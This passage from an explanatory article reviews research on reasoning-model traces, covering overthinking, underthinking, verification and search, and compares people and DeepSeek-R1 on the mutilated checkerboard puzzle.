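The labels also show that, across the reasoning models, reading and exploring are concentrated near the start of a trace, implementing peaks in the middle, and verifying increases towards the end. Li and colleagues then looked for short sequences of labels that distinguish reasoning traces from other models' answers. The most distinctive were loops in which a reasoning model explores, pauses to assess its progress and explores again, or checks something and goes back to exploring. The other models mostly go from analysis to calculation without turning back.

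This comparison measures whether a sequence occurs anywhere in a text. A sequence has many more chances to occur in a trace 13 times as long, so some of the difference would appear even if both kinds of model looped at the same rate.

Whether the loops help is a separate question. Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 500 traces from five open reasoning models, using the labels to predict which answers were correct. Features with positive weights are associated with correct answers, and those with negative weights are associated with wrong answers.

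Moving from exploring to monitoring had the largest positive weight (+0.41), followed by moving from exploring to analysing (+0.31). The share of the whole trace spent exploring had the largest negative weight (−0.54). Moving straight from exploring to verifying (−0.45) or to the answer (−0.41) also went with wrong answers. Li and colleagues think that a model that goes straight to verifying is checking an idea before it has worked the idea out. This suggests that it helps to pause after a guess and think about the problem again instead of testing the guess immediately.

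These patterns may not be causal. A model explores more on hard problems and is also more likely to fail on them, and the regression had no measure of difficulty. The strongest positive feature also depends on the monitoring label, which GPT-5 assigned least reliably.

Comparing many traces of the same problem would remove the effect of difficulty. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), which examines bursts of backtracking, has suitable data, with 100 traces from Qwen3-8B on each of 60 competition problems. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, also labelled the traces.

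### What shorter traces leave out

Several research groups have trained models to write less, and ThinkARM shows which parts of the trace disappear. Li and colleagues compared a small model trained on R1's output, which averaged 9,897 tokens per problem, with three versions trained to write shorter traces. L1 trains the model to keep to a length the user sets, ThinkPrune trains it under a token limit, and Arora and Zanette's method trains it to adjust its effort to the difficulty of the task.

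| Method | Average tokens | Total cut | Analysing | Implementing | Exploring | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2,437 | 75% | 83% | 76% | 72% | 85% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 59% | 68% | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 46% | 44% | 42% | 64% | 53% |

All three methods cut verifying by more than they cut the trace as a whole. L1 and ThinkPrune also removed a large share of the analysis, including many of the loops in which the model analyses, verifies and analyses again. Li and colleagues conclude that Arora and Zanette's method best preserves the original pattern. It does best preserve the overall proportions, but it cut exploring by nearly two thirds while halving the trace.

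A trace can get shorter without its composition changing. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) applies the same eight labels to traces from ConfSFT, a method that uses the model's own confidence as a training signal. The traces became shorter, but the shares of implementing, exploring and verifying hardly changed. Each part shrank by about the same proportion, which would make sense if all of them contained some excess, not just exploring and verifying.

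### Restarts and abandoned lines

Some of the length comes from restarts. A restart is useful if the old approach was hopeless, but a model can also abandon a good approach before following it through, which is called underthinking.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) gives an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. Within 411 tokens, the model recognises that the two equations in the problem describe ellipses, and it could have continued from there to the answer. Instead it goes through 24 more approaches over another 7,270 tokens and ends with a guess.

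To study this more widely, Wang and colleagues had a language model find the points where a trace switches direction, often marked by a word like "alternatively". They call the text between two switches a thought. In the reasoning models they studied, wrong answers contained over five times as many switches as correct ones and more than three times as many tokens. The models also switched more on harder problems, so part of this gap reflects difficulty, as it does with exploring.

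Their underthinking score measures how much of a wrong answer comes after the first promising thought. For the ellipse problem, the first thought ends at token 411 of 7,681, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. An answer with no promising thought scores 0, because there was no good thought to abandon. The score for a set of problems is the average over the wrong answers. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 0.65 and R1 0.37. R1 had a higher score, 0.65, on the hardest problems in an easier set, although it answered over 92% of them correctly.

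This analysis depends on which thoughts count as promising. Wang and colleagues gave two models each thought along with the correct answer, and counted the thought as promising if either model rated it with full confidence as leading to that answer. By this standard, over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one promising thought.

The 70% figure could be largely a product of the method. In a test on 90 thoughts, the two judges wrongly accepted about 18% of the bad ones. If a trace contains ten thoughts, all of them bad, and the judges' errors are independent, the chance that they accept at least one is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads a problem may do so throughout, but the effect could still be large.

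An experiment gives better evidence. A model scores every possible next token, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from the scores of words like "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought, which divides the odds of such a word by e³, or about 20. After those 600 tokens, the model can switch ideas freely. If models often abandon good ideas, this penalty should make them more accurate.

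It did, but the gains were uneven. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B-Preview rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. R1 rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, although the number of switching words in its traces fell from 13.8 to 5.7. Most of R1's switching therefore seems to have done little harm. Instructing R1 to finish every idea barely reduced the switching and slightly lowered its accuracy. QwQ's gain also needs some caution, because small changes in settings moved its accuracy by several points. On older problems, extending a penalty of the same strength from 300 tokens to 400 raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 39.3%.

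Models may also switch because they lack the knowledge to continue. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao et al., 2025) compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on graduate-level science questions. The smaller models often failed to settle on a theory or applied the wrong one, and they kept changing hypotheses and going in circles. The largest was better at recalling the knowledge it needed and sticking to its line of analysis. Forcing a small model to persist would help little if it had no sound idea to pursue.

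More recent work tries to discourage only the unnecessary switches. According to *SteadyThought* (2026), models still often find a reliable approach early and then switch many more times, and most remedies suppress good and bad switches alike. Its method goes back to a point where the model switched, prevents further switching and has the model follow the earlier approach to an answer. Training then encourages the model to persist with promising approaches and discourages unnecessary switches. This is also a better test of a switch than asking a judge, because it shows whether the model could have reached an answer without switching.

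Papers use different names for producing many candidate solutions without exploring the promising ones. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists it as a form of overthinking, while Wang and colleagues call it underthinking. A trace can easily fit both descriptions, since a model that drops good ideas too soon may go on to write thousands of useless tokens.

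Wang and colleagues describe their penalty on switching as bringing models closer to human problem solving, in which sustained work on one approach often succeeds. Schoenfeld's students failed in the opposite way from the models, by persisting too long. His mathematician dropped most ideas quickly, as the models do, but tested them first. The models seem to lack the mathematician's judgement about which ideas to drop, and a penalty on switching can't supply it.

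### Labels made for people

Sorting sentences into Schoenfeld's categories can make traces look more human than the evidence supports. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that in R1's SAT answers, planning often leads to implementing and exploring often leads to analysing. They took this as strong alignment with human behaviour, but neither their study nor ThinkARM included human transcripts of the same problems for comparison.

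Some of the resemblance comes from the task, as it did with the order of the letters in Simon and Newell's cryptarithm. Any solver has to read a problem before working on it, and can't check an answer before reaching one.

Fixed categories can also hide differences. Chen and colleagues had a language model compare traces from pairs of reasoning models and list features that distinguished them, then used those features to identify which model had written a trace. When the models differed only in size, this method was on average 11.7 percentage points more accurate than one using a list that researchers had drawn up in advance. It found habits missing from the predefined list, such as writing out a molecule's structure to "visualize" it. On one set of mathematics problems, though, the predefined list did about as well in several comparisons.

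The hardest thing to establish from labels is control, meaning whether monitoring changes what a solver does next. Schoenfeld was interested in monitoring because it can have this effect. ThinkARM labels a sentence as monitoring if it expresses doubt or assesses progress, whether or not it affects what follows. One test would be to delete a "wait, hold on" from a trace, let the model continue from there, and see whether it still backtracks.

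A model can also learn how to divide up a trace by imitating another model. The smallest model Li and colleagues studied was trained on R1's output and is more than 400 times smaller than R1. It used 13% of its tokens for exploring and 11% for verifying, close to R1's 9% and 10%. We can't tell from these figures alone whether it also learned when to explore and what to check.

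## Listing cases or finding an abstraction

A solver with too many cases to list can look for a property that all of them share. Such a property reduced the question about the endings of square numbers to ten cases, and in the mutilated checkerboard puzzle it makes listing unnecessary. People and a reasoning model can be compared directly on this puzzle, because psychologists have watched people work on it and researchers have published parts of a model's trace for it.

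### Thirty-one dominoes

Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, pose a puzzle with a plain board of 64 squares and dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. Thirty-two dominoes easily cover the whole board. If someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corner squares, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 without overlapping or hanging over the edge?

Thirty-one dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other.

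Trying placements would take much longer. The full board has 12,988,816 different coverings, according to a formula physicists found in 1961, which multiplies together the 16 values of 4cos²(jπ/9) + 4cos²(kπ/9), with j and k each running from 1 to 4. Removing the two dominoes that lie on the corners to be cut, and then cutting those corners off, turns each covering into a different failed attempt on the cut board, with 30 dominoes in place and two uncovered squares at opposite ends. There are therefore at least that many ways to fail by a single domino. A person who tried one a minute, day and night, would need almost 25 years, without counting the attempts that get stuck earlier.

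The number of coverings grows quickly with the size of the board. A four-by-four board has 36, few enough for a patient person to settle the question by listing them, but a six-by-six board has 6,728. The colouring argument takes the same few lines at each size. It also gives certainty, whereas someone listing placements cannot rule out that the next one will work until they have tried them all.

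In *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), John McCarthy used this puzzle to define a creative solution as one that involves concepts found neither in the statement of the problem nor in the general knowledge surrounding it. Colour is such a concept when the board is plain. The definition applies to the solution, not the solver, so a program that recites the colouring argument from memory also gives a creative solution.

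Automated theorem provers benefit from new concepts too. According to the encyclopedia article *Mutilated chessboard problem*, resolution, a basic method of automated proof, allows short proofs of this result if the prover can use additional variables.

An abstraction can also carry over to other problems where a list of failed domino placements wouldn't help. In another of Batchelder and Alexander's puzzles, a worm eats all 27 small cubes in a block of cheese, always moving to a cube that shares a face with the last one. It starts at a corner and wants to finish with the cube in the middle. If the cubes are coloured alternately black and white, with black corners, the middle one is white. The worm's path alternates between the colours, so the 27th cube has the same colour as the first, and the worm can't finish in the middle.

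### How people come to see the colours

Batchelder and Alexander describe the checkerboard as a move problem, in which the solver takes permitted steps from a starting state towards a goal. The permitted steps are misleading here because they are so obvious that people start laying dominoes.

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied this in *In Search of Insight* (1990). Their participants typically spent a long time trying placements before they noticed parity, which here means whether the two colours balance. Kaplan and Simon gave different groups blank boards, coloured boards, or boards with the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares. People solved the puzzle faster when the board made the pairing easier to notice.

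Failed placements can lead to the solution. Any 30 dominoes on the cut board leave two squares of the same colour uncovered, so a person who compares several failures may notice what they have in common. Kaplan and Simon regarded noticing such constant features as an important route to the answer. Listing a few cases can therefore help a solver find an abstraction, provided the solver looks for a pattern in them.

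In *Thinking and Reasoning Lecture 2*, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke uses the puzzle to argue that reformulating a problem is the main way people avoid combinatorial explosion, where the number of cases grows beyond what anyone could search. If he is right, people's searches on paper are narrow partly because they chose a good formulation first.

People do not always find an abstraction. *AHA!* (Kaplan, 1988) discusses an older problem by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which people have to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it. Everyone solved the problem when the tacks lay beside the box, but only 42.9% did when the tacks were inside it. The objects were the same in both cases, so the difference was how readily people saw the box as a possible shelf.

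Kaplan also built a small neural network that simulated this problem. When he held fixed its goal of attaching the candle, the network returned to a rejected option, tacking up the candle itself, before it reached the solution of using the box. Kaplan compares this with overly goal-directed people, who often persist with one approach despite repeated failures. Language models are therefore not alone in returning to rejected ideas, although his simulation only illustrates the human habit.

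Prior knowledge can make the abstraction easier to find. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep*, found that chess experts did better on the mutilated checkerboard but had a weaker "aha" experience. A chess player already thinks of squares as light or dark, so the colouring may come to mind without much change in how they see the problem.

### A person and R1 on the same board

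The trace comes from *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison of people and models. The paper includes passages from two solutions to the checkerboard problem. A person thinking aloud used 166 tokens, or about 125 words, while DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632 tokens, 46 times as many.

The person first imagined the board in black and white, like a chessboard. They weren't sure what colour the two corners would be, but worked out from the pattern that both would be black. They then said that every domino covers one square of each colour, while the cut board has more white squares than black. They ended by saying this was probably it, and didn't check anything aloud.

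R1's trace also included the colours, but with an error. It listed the squares on the diagonal as alternating in colour, from black at (1,1) to white at (8,8). All the squares on a diagonal have the same colour, because each step moves one row and one column and so changes the colour twice. If the two corners had opposite colours, removing them would leave equal numbers of black and white squares, and the argument would fail.

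R1 then wrote that the corners might have the same colour after all, and went back to check. It also looked for "another reason" why the covering might be impossible. It reached the correct verdict, that the covering is impossible, but argued that the black and white counts balance while the parity of row plus column does not. This argument contradicts itself, because the parity of row plus column determines the colour of a square. The row and column numbers of the removed corners add up to 2 and 16, both even, so both corners have the same colour.

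The example is therefore a poor illustration of exhaustive search. In these passages R1 lists squares on a diagonal and possible reasons, not placements of dominoes. It had found the useful abstraction but misapplied it, and some of the trace's length comes from trying to get around that mistake. The people in Kaplan and Simon's experiment, who kept laying dominoes, searched more laboriously.

R1's search for another reason also suggests that it was already treating the covering as impossible. The puzzle is famous, so the answer was probably in its training text. The person may have seen the puzzle before too, since they turned to the chessboard pattern at once. A better test would be a variation in which the two missing corners are on the same side of the board. Those corners have opposite colours, and 31 dominoes can cover the rest, with three in the shortened row and four in each of the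 other seven. A solver who only remembers the answer to the original puzzle would get this wrong.

Kargupta and colleagues see the two solutions as an example of a wider difference: people turn to abstraction sooner on logical problems, while models often restate and list things at a surface level. Their annotators also repeatedly saw models go back over claims and paths they had already explored, without using what earlier checks had established. Unlike these models, Kaplan and Simon's successful participants learned from their failures.

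The difference in length reversed on a task without a definite answer, designing a reform of the American healthcare payment system. The person used 2,071 tokens and R1 used 747. The person decided to rank existing kinds of health system, found a university page describing four of them through a web search, and ranked them against several goals. To their surprise, paying doctors directly without insurance came out best. R1 broke the problem into parts, described the faults of the current system and went straight to a list of measures.

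This time it was the person who listed cases, in a fairly orderly way. They found the result of the ranking odd, so the extra length doesn't mean their answer was better. Some of the 2,071 tokens also come from reading the web page and describing the search aloud. Still, the example counts against a simple rule that models write more than people. Across their larger collection, Kargupta and colleagues found that models wrote longer traces for well-structured problems, which have clear goals and known ways to reach them, than for open-ended ones.

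### Fifty-four recordings and 192,709 traces

These two pairs of solutions come from a study by Kargupta and colleagues, which has a very large set of model traces and a very small set of human ones. The study lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from research in cognitive science. Four are properties that sound reasoning should have, such as logical coherence. Five concern control, including choosing a strategy and judging progress. Seven are ways of organising information, for example by cause or by position in space. The other twelve are operations, such as verifying, backtracking and generalising from particular cases.

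They applied this list to 192,709 traces from 18 sources that they count as models. Most of the traces, 169,792, come from 16 open text models working on the same 10,612 problems. Six of these models are smaller ones trained on R1's output, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Another 18,000 traces, from a collection about images, are not raw reasoning because people and other models had already edited them. GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element, using instructions that the researchers refined with human annotators.

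The human data are 54 think-aloud recordings from 18 people. Two annotators scored each element in each recording as absent, partly present or present, and the researchers kept the lower score when the annotators disagreed. Kargupta and colleagues used 30 hand-annotated traces for the comparison with models. Abstraction was strongly present in 54% of the human traces and 36% of the model traces. Self-awareness, defined here as assessing what one knows and whether one can solve the task, was strongly present in 49% of the human traces and 19% of the model traces. Models reasoned backwards from the goal more often than people did. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that people playing the Game of 24 seldom worked backwards.

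The wording is unclear about whether there were 30 traces on each side or 30 in total, and none of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 30 or 15. If there were 30 on each side, the gap in abstraction would be about five traces, which could easily be due to chance. The gap in self-awareness would be about nine traces, which is harder to attribute to chance, though comparing 28 elements makes it more likely that at least one large gap will appear by chance. The 54 recordings are also not independent, since they came from 18 people.

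Speech and text differ in ways that affect both results. A person who says "I'm not sure I know this" while looking at an unfamiliar question gives evidence of self-awareness that a silent solver would not. But Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks review evidence that people can't report some of the processes that lead to an insight. The 166 tokens therefore measure what the person said about the checkerboard, and the person may have searched more than they said.

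The model traces in the comparison came from models chosen at random from a pool that ranged from systems with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to R1, with 671 billion. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and Kargupta and colleagues left out commercial systems that return only summaries of their reasoning, so the comparison can't show how the strongest closed models of 2026 would handle the same problems.

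In the larger collection, self-awareness in a model's trace was associated with wrong answers on algorithmic problems (−0.141, on a scale where 0 means no association). A model that keeps remarking on its own uncertainty may be stuck. Using knowledge specific to a field had a clearer link with correct answers across problem types, but models did it in only 20.2% of traces. Attention to logical coherence appeared in 91% of traces and had a much weaker link with success. Annotators who read the traces found that models often looked for contradictions but failed to recognise them or respond to them effectively. R1's final argument about the checkerboard has this fault.

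Kargupta and colleagues then tested whether models could follow better patterns. They turned the patterns most associated with success into written instructions and gave them to 15 models. The largest improvement was 72%, by a small model on dilemmas, which are problems with no clearly satisfactory solution. With the instructions, several of the weaker models got worse on most kinds of problem, and every model scored zero on design problems.

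The researchers conclude that capable models have useful reasoning habits that they don't apply unprompted. The choice of test problems makes this less certain. Each model had previously solved half of its test problems and failed the other half, so it started from a score of 50%. On a second attempt without any help, a model that usually succeeds would tend to score above 50%, and one that usually fails would tend to score below it. The results roughly follow this pattern, with gains for the stronger models and losses for the weaker ones. Comparing them with a second attempt without instructions would show how much the instructions contributed.

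### Whether models list cases systematically

Listing cases works only if the solver covers all of them. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, asked whether reasoning models do this, and first defined what it would mean. They treat a problem as a set of states with rules about which state can follow which. A dead end is a state with no solution and no unexplored state within one step. They call a search systematic if it meets three conditions:

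- Every step obeys the rules of the problem (validity).
- The search reaches at least one solution (effectiveness).
- Every state in it is necessary, so that removing it would break the path or lose a solution or a dead end (necessity).

A search that fails any of these is wandering. Lu and colleagues found eight kinds of error in model traces and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Error | What the model does |
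|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | Uses a state outside the problem, such as a number it doesn't have |
| | Procedure omission | Skips part of the search or stops too early |
| | Incorrect backtracking | Returns to the wrong earlier state |
| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | Tries something it has already tried |
| | Infinite self-loop | Repeats the same few steps without end |
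| Evaluation error | State staleness | Works from information that is out of date |
| | Execution error | Makes a mistake in a calculation or a lookup |
| | Unfaithful conclusion | Gives an answer that doesn't match its working |

Given 12, 13, 2 and 8 in the Game of 24, Claude Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 among other attempts before finding 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. QwQ-32B, given the same numbers, alternated between two attempts 90 times until it reached its token limit without giving an answer.

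Small gaps in a search can remain hidden on easy problems. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which the solver makes d choices between two branches, and m of the final positions are solutions. At a given choice, the solver notices the branch it needs with probability q. They calculate the probability of finding at least one solution as 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m. The table gives the results for a solver that overlooks a needed branch 1% of the time.

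| Choices (d) | Success with one solution | Success with ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 200 | 14% | 77% |
| 300 | 5% | 40% |

With ten solutions, the solver looks almost perfect up to 100 choices, but its success rate drops quickly beyond that. A test of only shallow problems would miss this weakness. The formula assumes that the solver's chance of finding one solution doesn't depend on whether it finds the others. In a real tree, solutions share branches, so a solver that overlooks one early branch can miss several solutions at once, and its performance would fall sooner.

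Lu and colleagues measured coverage by asking six models to list every distinct arrangement of a set with repeated elements. For A, A and B, the complete list is AAB, ABA and BAA. The models included R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. All six found a smaller share of the arrangements as the lists grew longer, and the small models declined fastest. The models didn't need a better idea, because the procedure for listing the arrangements was simple even when there were many. The three smallest models had a limit of 32,768 tokens, which could also cut a very long list short.

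The study had no human participants, so we can't tell from it whether people would leave fewer gaps. De Groot's chess players would fail the test of necessity, because they went through the same positions again whenever they returned to a move. People therefore wander too by this definition, although the players usually returned to extend a line, while Sonnet 3.7 only repeated the same sum.

The definition also fits poorly with problems that have no solution. A solver who ruled out every placement on the mutilated checkerboard would have searched it completely, but would fail the test of effectiveness because no placement covers the board. For such a problem, the goal would have to be a proof, and the solver would have to search among arguments instead of placements.

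### One long search or many separate attempts

A model that loses track of a long search could instead make many short, independent attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on CountDown and Sudoku in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. CountDown is the Game of 24 with a target that changes from puzzle to puzzle. The Sudoku grids were hard, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

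The researchers trained two kinds of small model from scratch for each game. One kind learned from complete records of a depth-first search, including its wrong turns, and wrote out a single long search for each puzzle. Depth-first search follows one line to its end, then backs up to the last choice. The other kind learned only from correct solutions. It made many separate attempts at each puzzle and succeeded if any was right.

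Qin and colleagues compared separate attempts with a single long search, giving both the same amount of computation. This puts long traces at a disadvantage, because a model refers back to everything it has written as it produces each new token, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the length. Separate attempts did better on CountDown, while the single long search did better on Sudoku.

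One reason for the result on CountDown was that the searching model learned the faults of the search program whose records it was trained on. It tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles where the program had made many. The program solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and making the model larger didn't help. The model trained on solutions had no search records to imitate, and it found most of its answers within ten attempts. Qin and colleagues contrast the searching model with a child, who understands that the aim of correcting a mistake is to get the right answer, whereas a model trained on records of search also learns to make the mistake first.

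The other reason was that the model wrote too much. When Qin and colleagues removed one step from the written records, the model learned to do that step silently and became about as good as the one making separate attempts. A model needs to write down much of what a person would do in their head, but this experiment shows that it doesn't need to write down all of it.

Qin and colleagues attribute the opposite result on Sudoku mainly to depth. A Sudoku solver has to get dozens of choices right in a row, which a fresh attempt seldom does, while a CountDown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations. The training records also differed in quality. The Sudoku search program, which solved 98% of the puzzles, first applied seven techniques that people commonly use to eliminate candidates, and guessed only when these ran out. The more successful search was therefore close to what a careful person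 does with pencil marks, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of backtracking from that of the deductions.

Reinforcement learning then changed how the models searched. On CountDown, the searching model rose to almost 70% of the test puzzles, compared with its teacher's 57%, and the set of puzzles it solved became less similar to the teacher's. It no longer followed the procedure it had first learned to imitate. The other model learned to solve 82 of 200 puzzles on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra attempts helped much less than before.

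These models had between 3 million and 144 million parameters and were not trained on human text, so the results may not carry over to a system like R1. The comparison also relies on a program that can immediately check whether an expression equals the target or a grid obeys the rules, so one success among 64 attempts is enough. For a proof or a healthcare reform, someone would have to read all 64 attempts and decide which was right.

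## Checking an answer again and again

A solver without a program to check its answer has to check the answer itself, as R1 did when it kept returning to the eight people at the round table. Researchers often measure this repeated checking by how much of a trace comes after the answer.

### The post-answer share

The post-answer share is the fraction of a trace that comes after the answer first appears. If the trace is T tokens long and the answer first appears at token t, the share is (T − t) / T.

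*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) discusses a problem from AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. The task is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22, then subtract 2,025 from the count. There are 2,304 such numbers, so the answer is 279. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and first reaches 279 at token 3,000, the remaining 7,000 tokens give a post-answer share of 70%.

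Some studies start counting at the first correct answer, and others at the first answer that matches the model's final one. The two methods give the same result when the model ends with the correct answer but can differ when it doesn't. The table shows four invented traces of 10,000 tokens for this problem, where 255 is a wrong answer.

| Answers in the trace | Share after the first correct answer | Share after the first match with the final answer |
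|---|---|---|
| 279 at token 3,000, kept to the end | 70% | 70% |
| 279 at 3,000, replaced by 255 at 6,000 | 70% | 40% |
| 255 at 6,000, kept to the end | undefined | 40% |
| 279 at 3,000, 255 at 6,000, 279 again at 9,000 | 70% | 70% |

Both methods count the text after token 6,000 in the last trace as coming after the answer, but the model needed that text to recover from its mistake. A trace can therefore have a high post-answer share without much waste. Even in the first trace, the model may have had good reason to check 279 once before giving it.

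The measure goes back to *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, which Xingyu Chen, Jiahao Xu and colleagues published in December 2024. Lee and colleagues credit them with naming overthinking in models like OpenAI's o1 and showing that these models use too much computation on simple problems. The paper defines outcome efficiency as the average of t/T over the responses that contain the correct answer. The post-answer share is 1 minus this average.

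### How much of a trace comes after the answer

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent measurement in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*. They divided the traces of five open models into steps of roughly a paragraph and made the model give an answer after each step. They then found the earliest forced answer that matched the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science, each model wrote between 41% and 52% of its tokens after that point. The strongest of the five, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, wrote over half.

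A model can be forced to answer well before it would have written an answer itself. A model that has set up the count of eight-digit numbers might correctly guess 279 before finishing the calculation. Part of the 41–52% may therefore be work that a careful person would also want to finish.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) also used forced answers, but counted the steps after the first correct one. It tested Qwen3 and another open model, InternS1, on AIME 2025 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 wrote an average of 372.5 steps and reached its first correct answer after an average of 29.9. Calculated from average lengths like these, the share of steps after the first correct answer ranged from 72% to 92% across the two models and two sets of problems.

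On other problems, little text follows the answer. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), models answer questions about networks of up to 160 nodes, such as how many London streets lie within a certain number of junctions of a given street. Alibaba's QwQ-32B had an outcome efficiency above 0.88 on every graph task, meaning that less than 12% of its text came after the answer. It was less efficient on the mathematics problems that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison.

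| Study | Where the count starts | Problems | Share after that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | First forced answer that matches the final one | Mathematics and science | 41–52% of tokens |
| Caldarella and colleagues | First forced answer that is correct | Mathematics and science | About 72–92% of steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | First correct answer found in the text | Networks | Under 12% of tokens |

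The studies' different starting points explain some of these differences. Zhang and colleagues had another model find the correct answer in the text, and a written answer usually comes later than a forced one. Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer after every line break, while Min and colleagues used longer steps. Forcing answers more often gives a model more chances to be right early, sometimes by luck.

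Memory may matter too. When Caldarella and colleagues made Qwen3 answer AIME 2025 problems without reasoning, it was right 25% of the time. Guessing can't explain this, because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model must have done some of the work without writing it out or seen some of the problems in training. Either way, on those problems it could give the correct answer before the trace began, so the whole trace counts as coming after the answer.

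The type of problem also affects the post-answer share. To count the nodes within three links of a starting point, a model has to find the neighbours of one node after another, and it doesn't have the total until it finishes the last one. If it checks each list of neighbours once along the way and stops as soon as it has the total, checking might take up half of the trace while the post-answer share is close to zero. QwQ-32B's traces follow this pattern, with a lot of checking and little text after the answer.

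### What the checks find

Zhang and colleagues split QwQ-32B's traces at words like "wait", "but" and "so", where the model's next word tends to be least predictable. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, then classified each segment as a check, a change of strategy or something else, and counted a check as effective if it correctly identified an earlier error. On most tasks, fewer than 30% of checks were effective. Most checks repeated earlier steps or added irrelevant material.

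This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many errors there were to find. If 80% of the steps a model checks are already correct, even a perfect check will find an error only 20% of the time. Checking a correct step can still be worthwhile, because the step might have been wrong. A low yield can mean that the checks are poor, that the work is good, or that the model is checking steps it has already confirmed.

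Zhang and colleagues sorted the faults in wrong answers from a related model, Qwen3-32B, by type. Mistakes in carrying out a procedure, such as leaving out a node or failing to update a running total, made up 35% of the faults on one group of tasks and 49% on another. Choosing the wrong procedure accounted for less than 6% on both. A careful recheck should catch many mistakes in carrying out a procedure, so the checks were probably poor as well as numerous.

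Lee and colleagues cite a larger analysis, *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which also found that models spend much of their reasoning confirming results and rarely catch errors by doing so. Suppressing these checks cut token use by 20.3%.

### How a model loses a right answer

Checking can also do harm. Caldarella and colleagues call overthinking "verbose" when the model keeps reasoning but leaves a correct answer in place, and "harmful" when the model was right at some point but ends up wrong. The table gives their results for the two language models.

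| Model | Problems | Right at the end | Right at some point | Right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Qwen3 would have solved almost all of the AIME problems if it had always stopped at its first correct answer. No real method can do this, because it would have to know the correct answer in advance.

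The losses on GPQA are probably overstated. With only four options, a model that wavers between them is likely to name the right one at some point, and Caldarella and colleagues count that as a correct answer. They reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%) in their main experiments, which used models that reason about images. If lucky guesses were the main cause, it should have been more common on the multiple-choice questions. This is a fair point, but the two groups contain different questions, and those without options may have been harder. Lucky guesses matter much less on AIME, although a set of 30 problems gives only a rough estimate.

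Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, analyzed 4,842 traces from the image-reasoning models to find the cause, comparing the last point at which each model was right with how the trace ended. Most of the errors were in logic or in reading the image, and calculation errors were never the most common kind. In one trace, a model correctly counted six missing bricks in a wall, then misread one side of the picture and changed its answer to five. In another, a model was asked which animal would become less common if the gulls disappeared. It correctly chose krill, then switched to herring, although its own explanation was that herring would become more common.

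A model can also lose a right answer without finding an error in it. Lee and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. On the problem about eight-digit numbers, it correctly calculated 2,304 − 2,025 = 279. It then began to verify the answer, got 279 again and proposed another approach. Later it wrote that the answer might be 279 but still needed checking. It reached its token limit without giving a final answer, which scores the same as a wrong one. Some of the losses on AIME in the table may have happened this way.

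### Long traces and hard problems

Traces that end in wrong answers tend to be longer and contain more checking. As with exploring and switching, this may be partly because the problems are harder.

To control for length, Lee and colleagues sorted 960 traces from the Nvidia model, 32 for each problem in AIME 2024, into five groups by word count. They counted how often numbers recurred in calculations, as a sign that the model was recalculating the same values. Wrong traces had more recurrences per 100 words than correct ones in every group except the longest. The rates were 14.6 and 4.9 in the shortest group, and 9.9 and 5.2 in the next.

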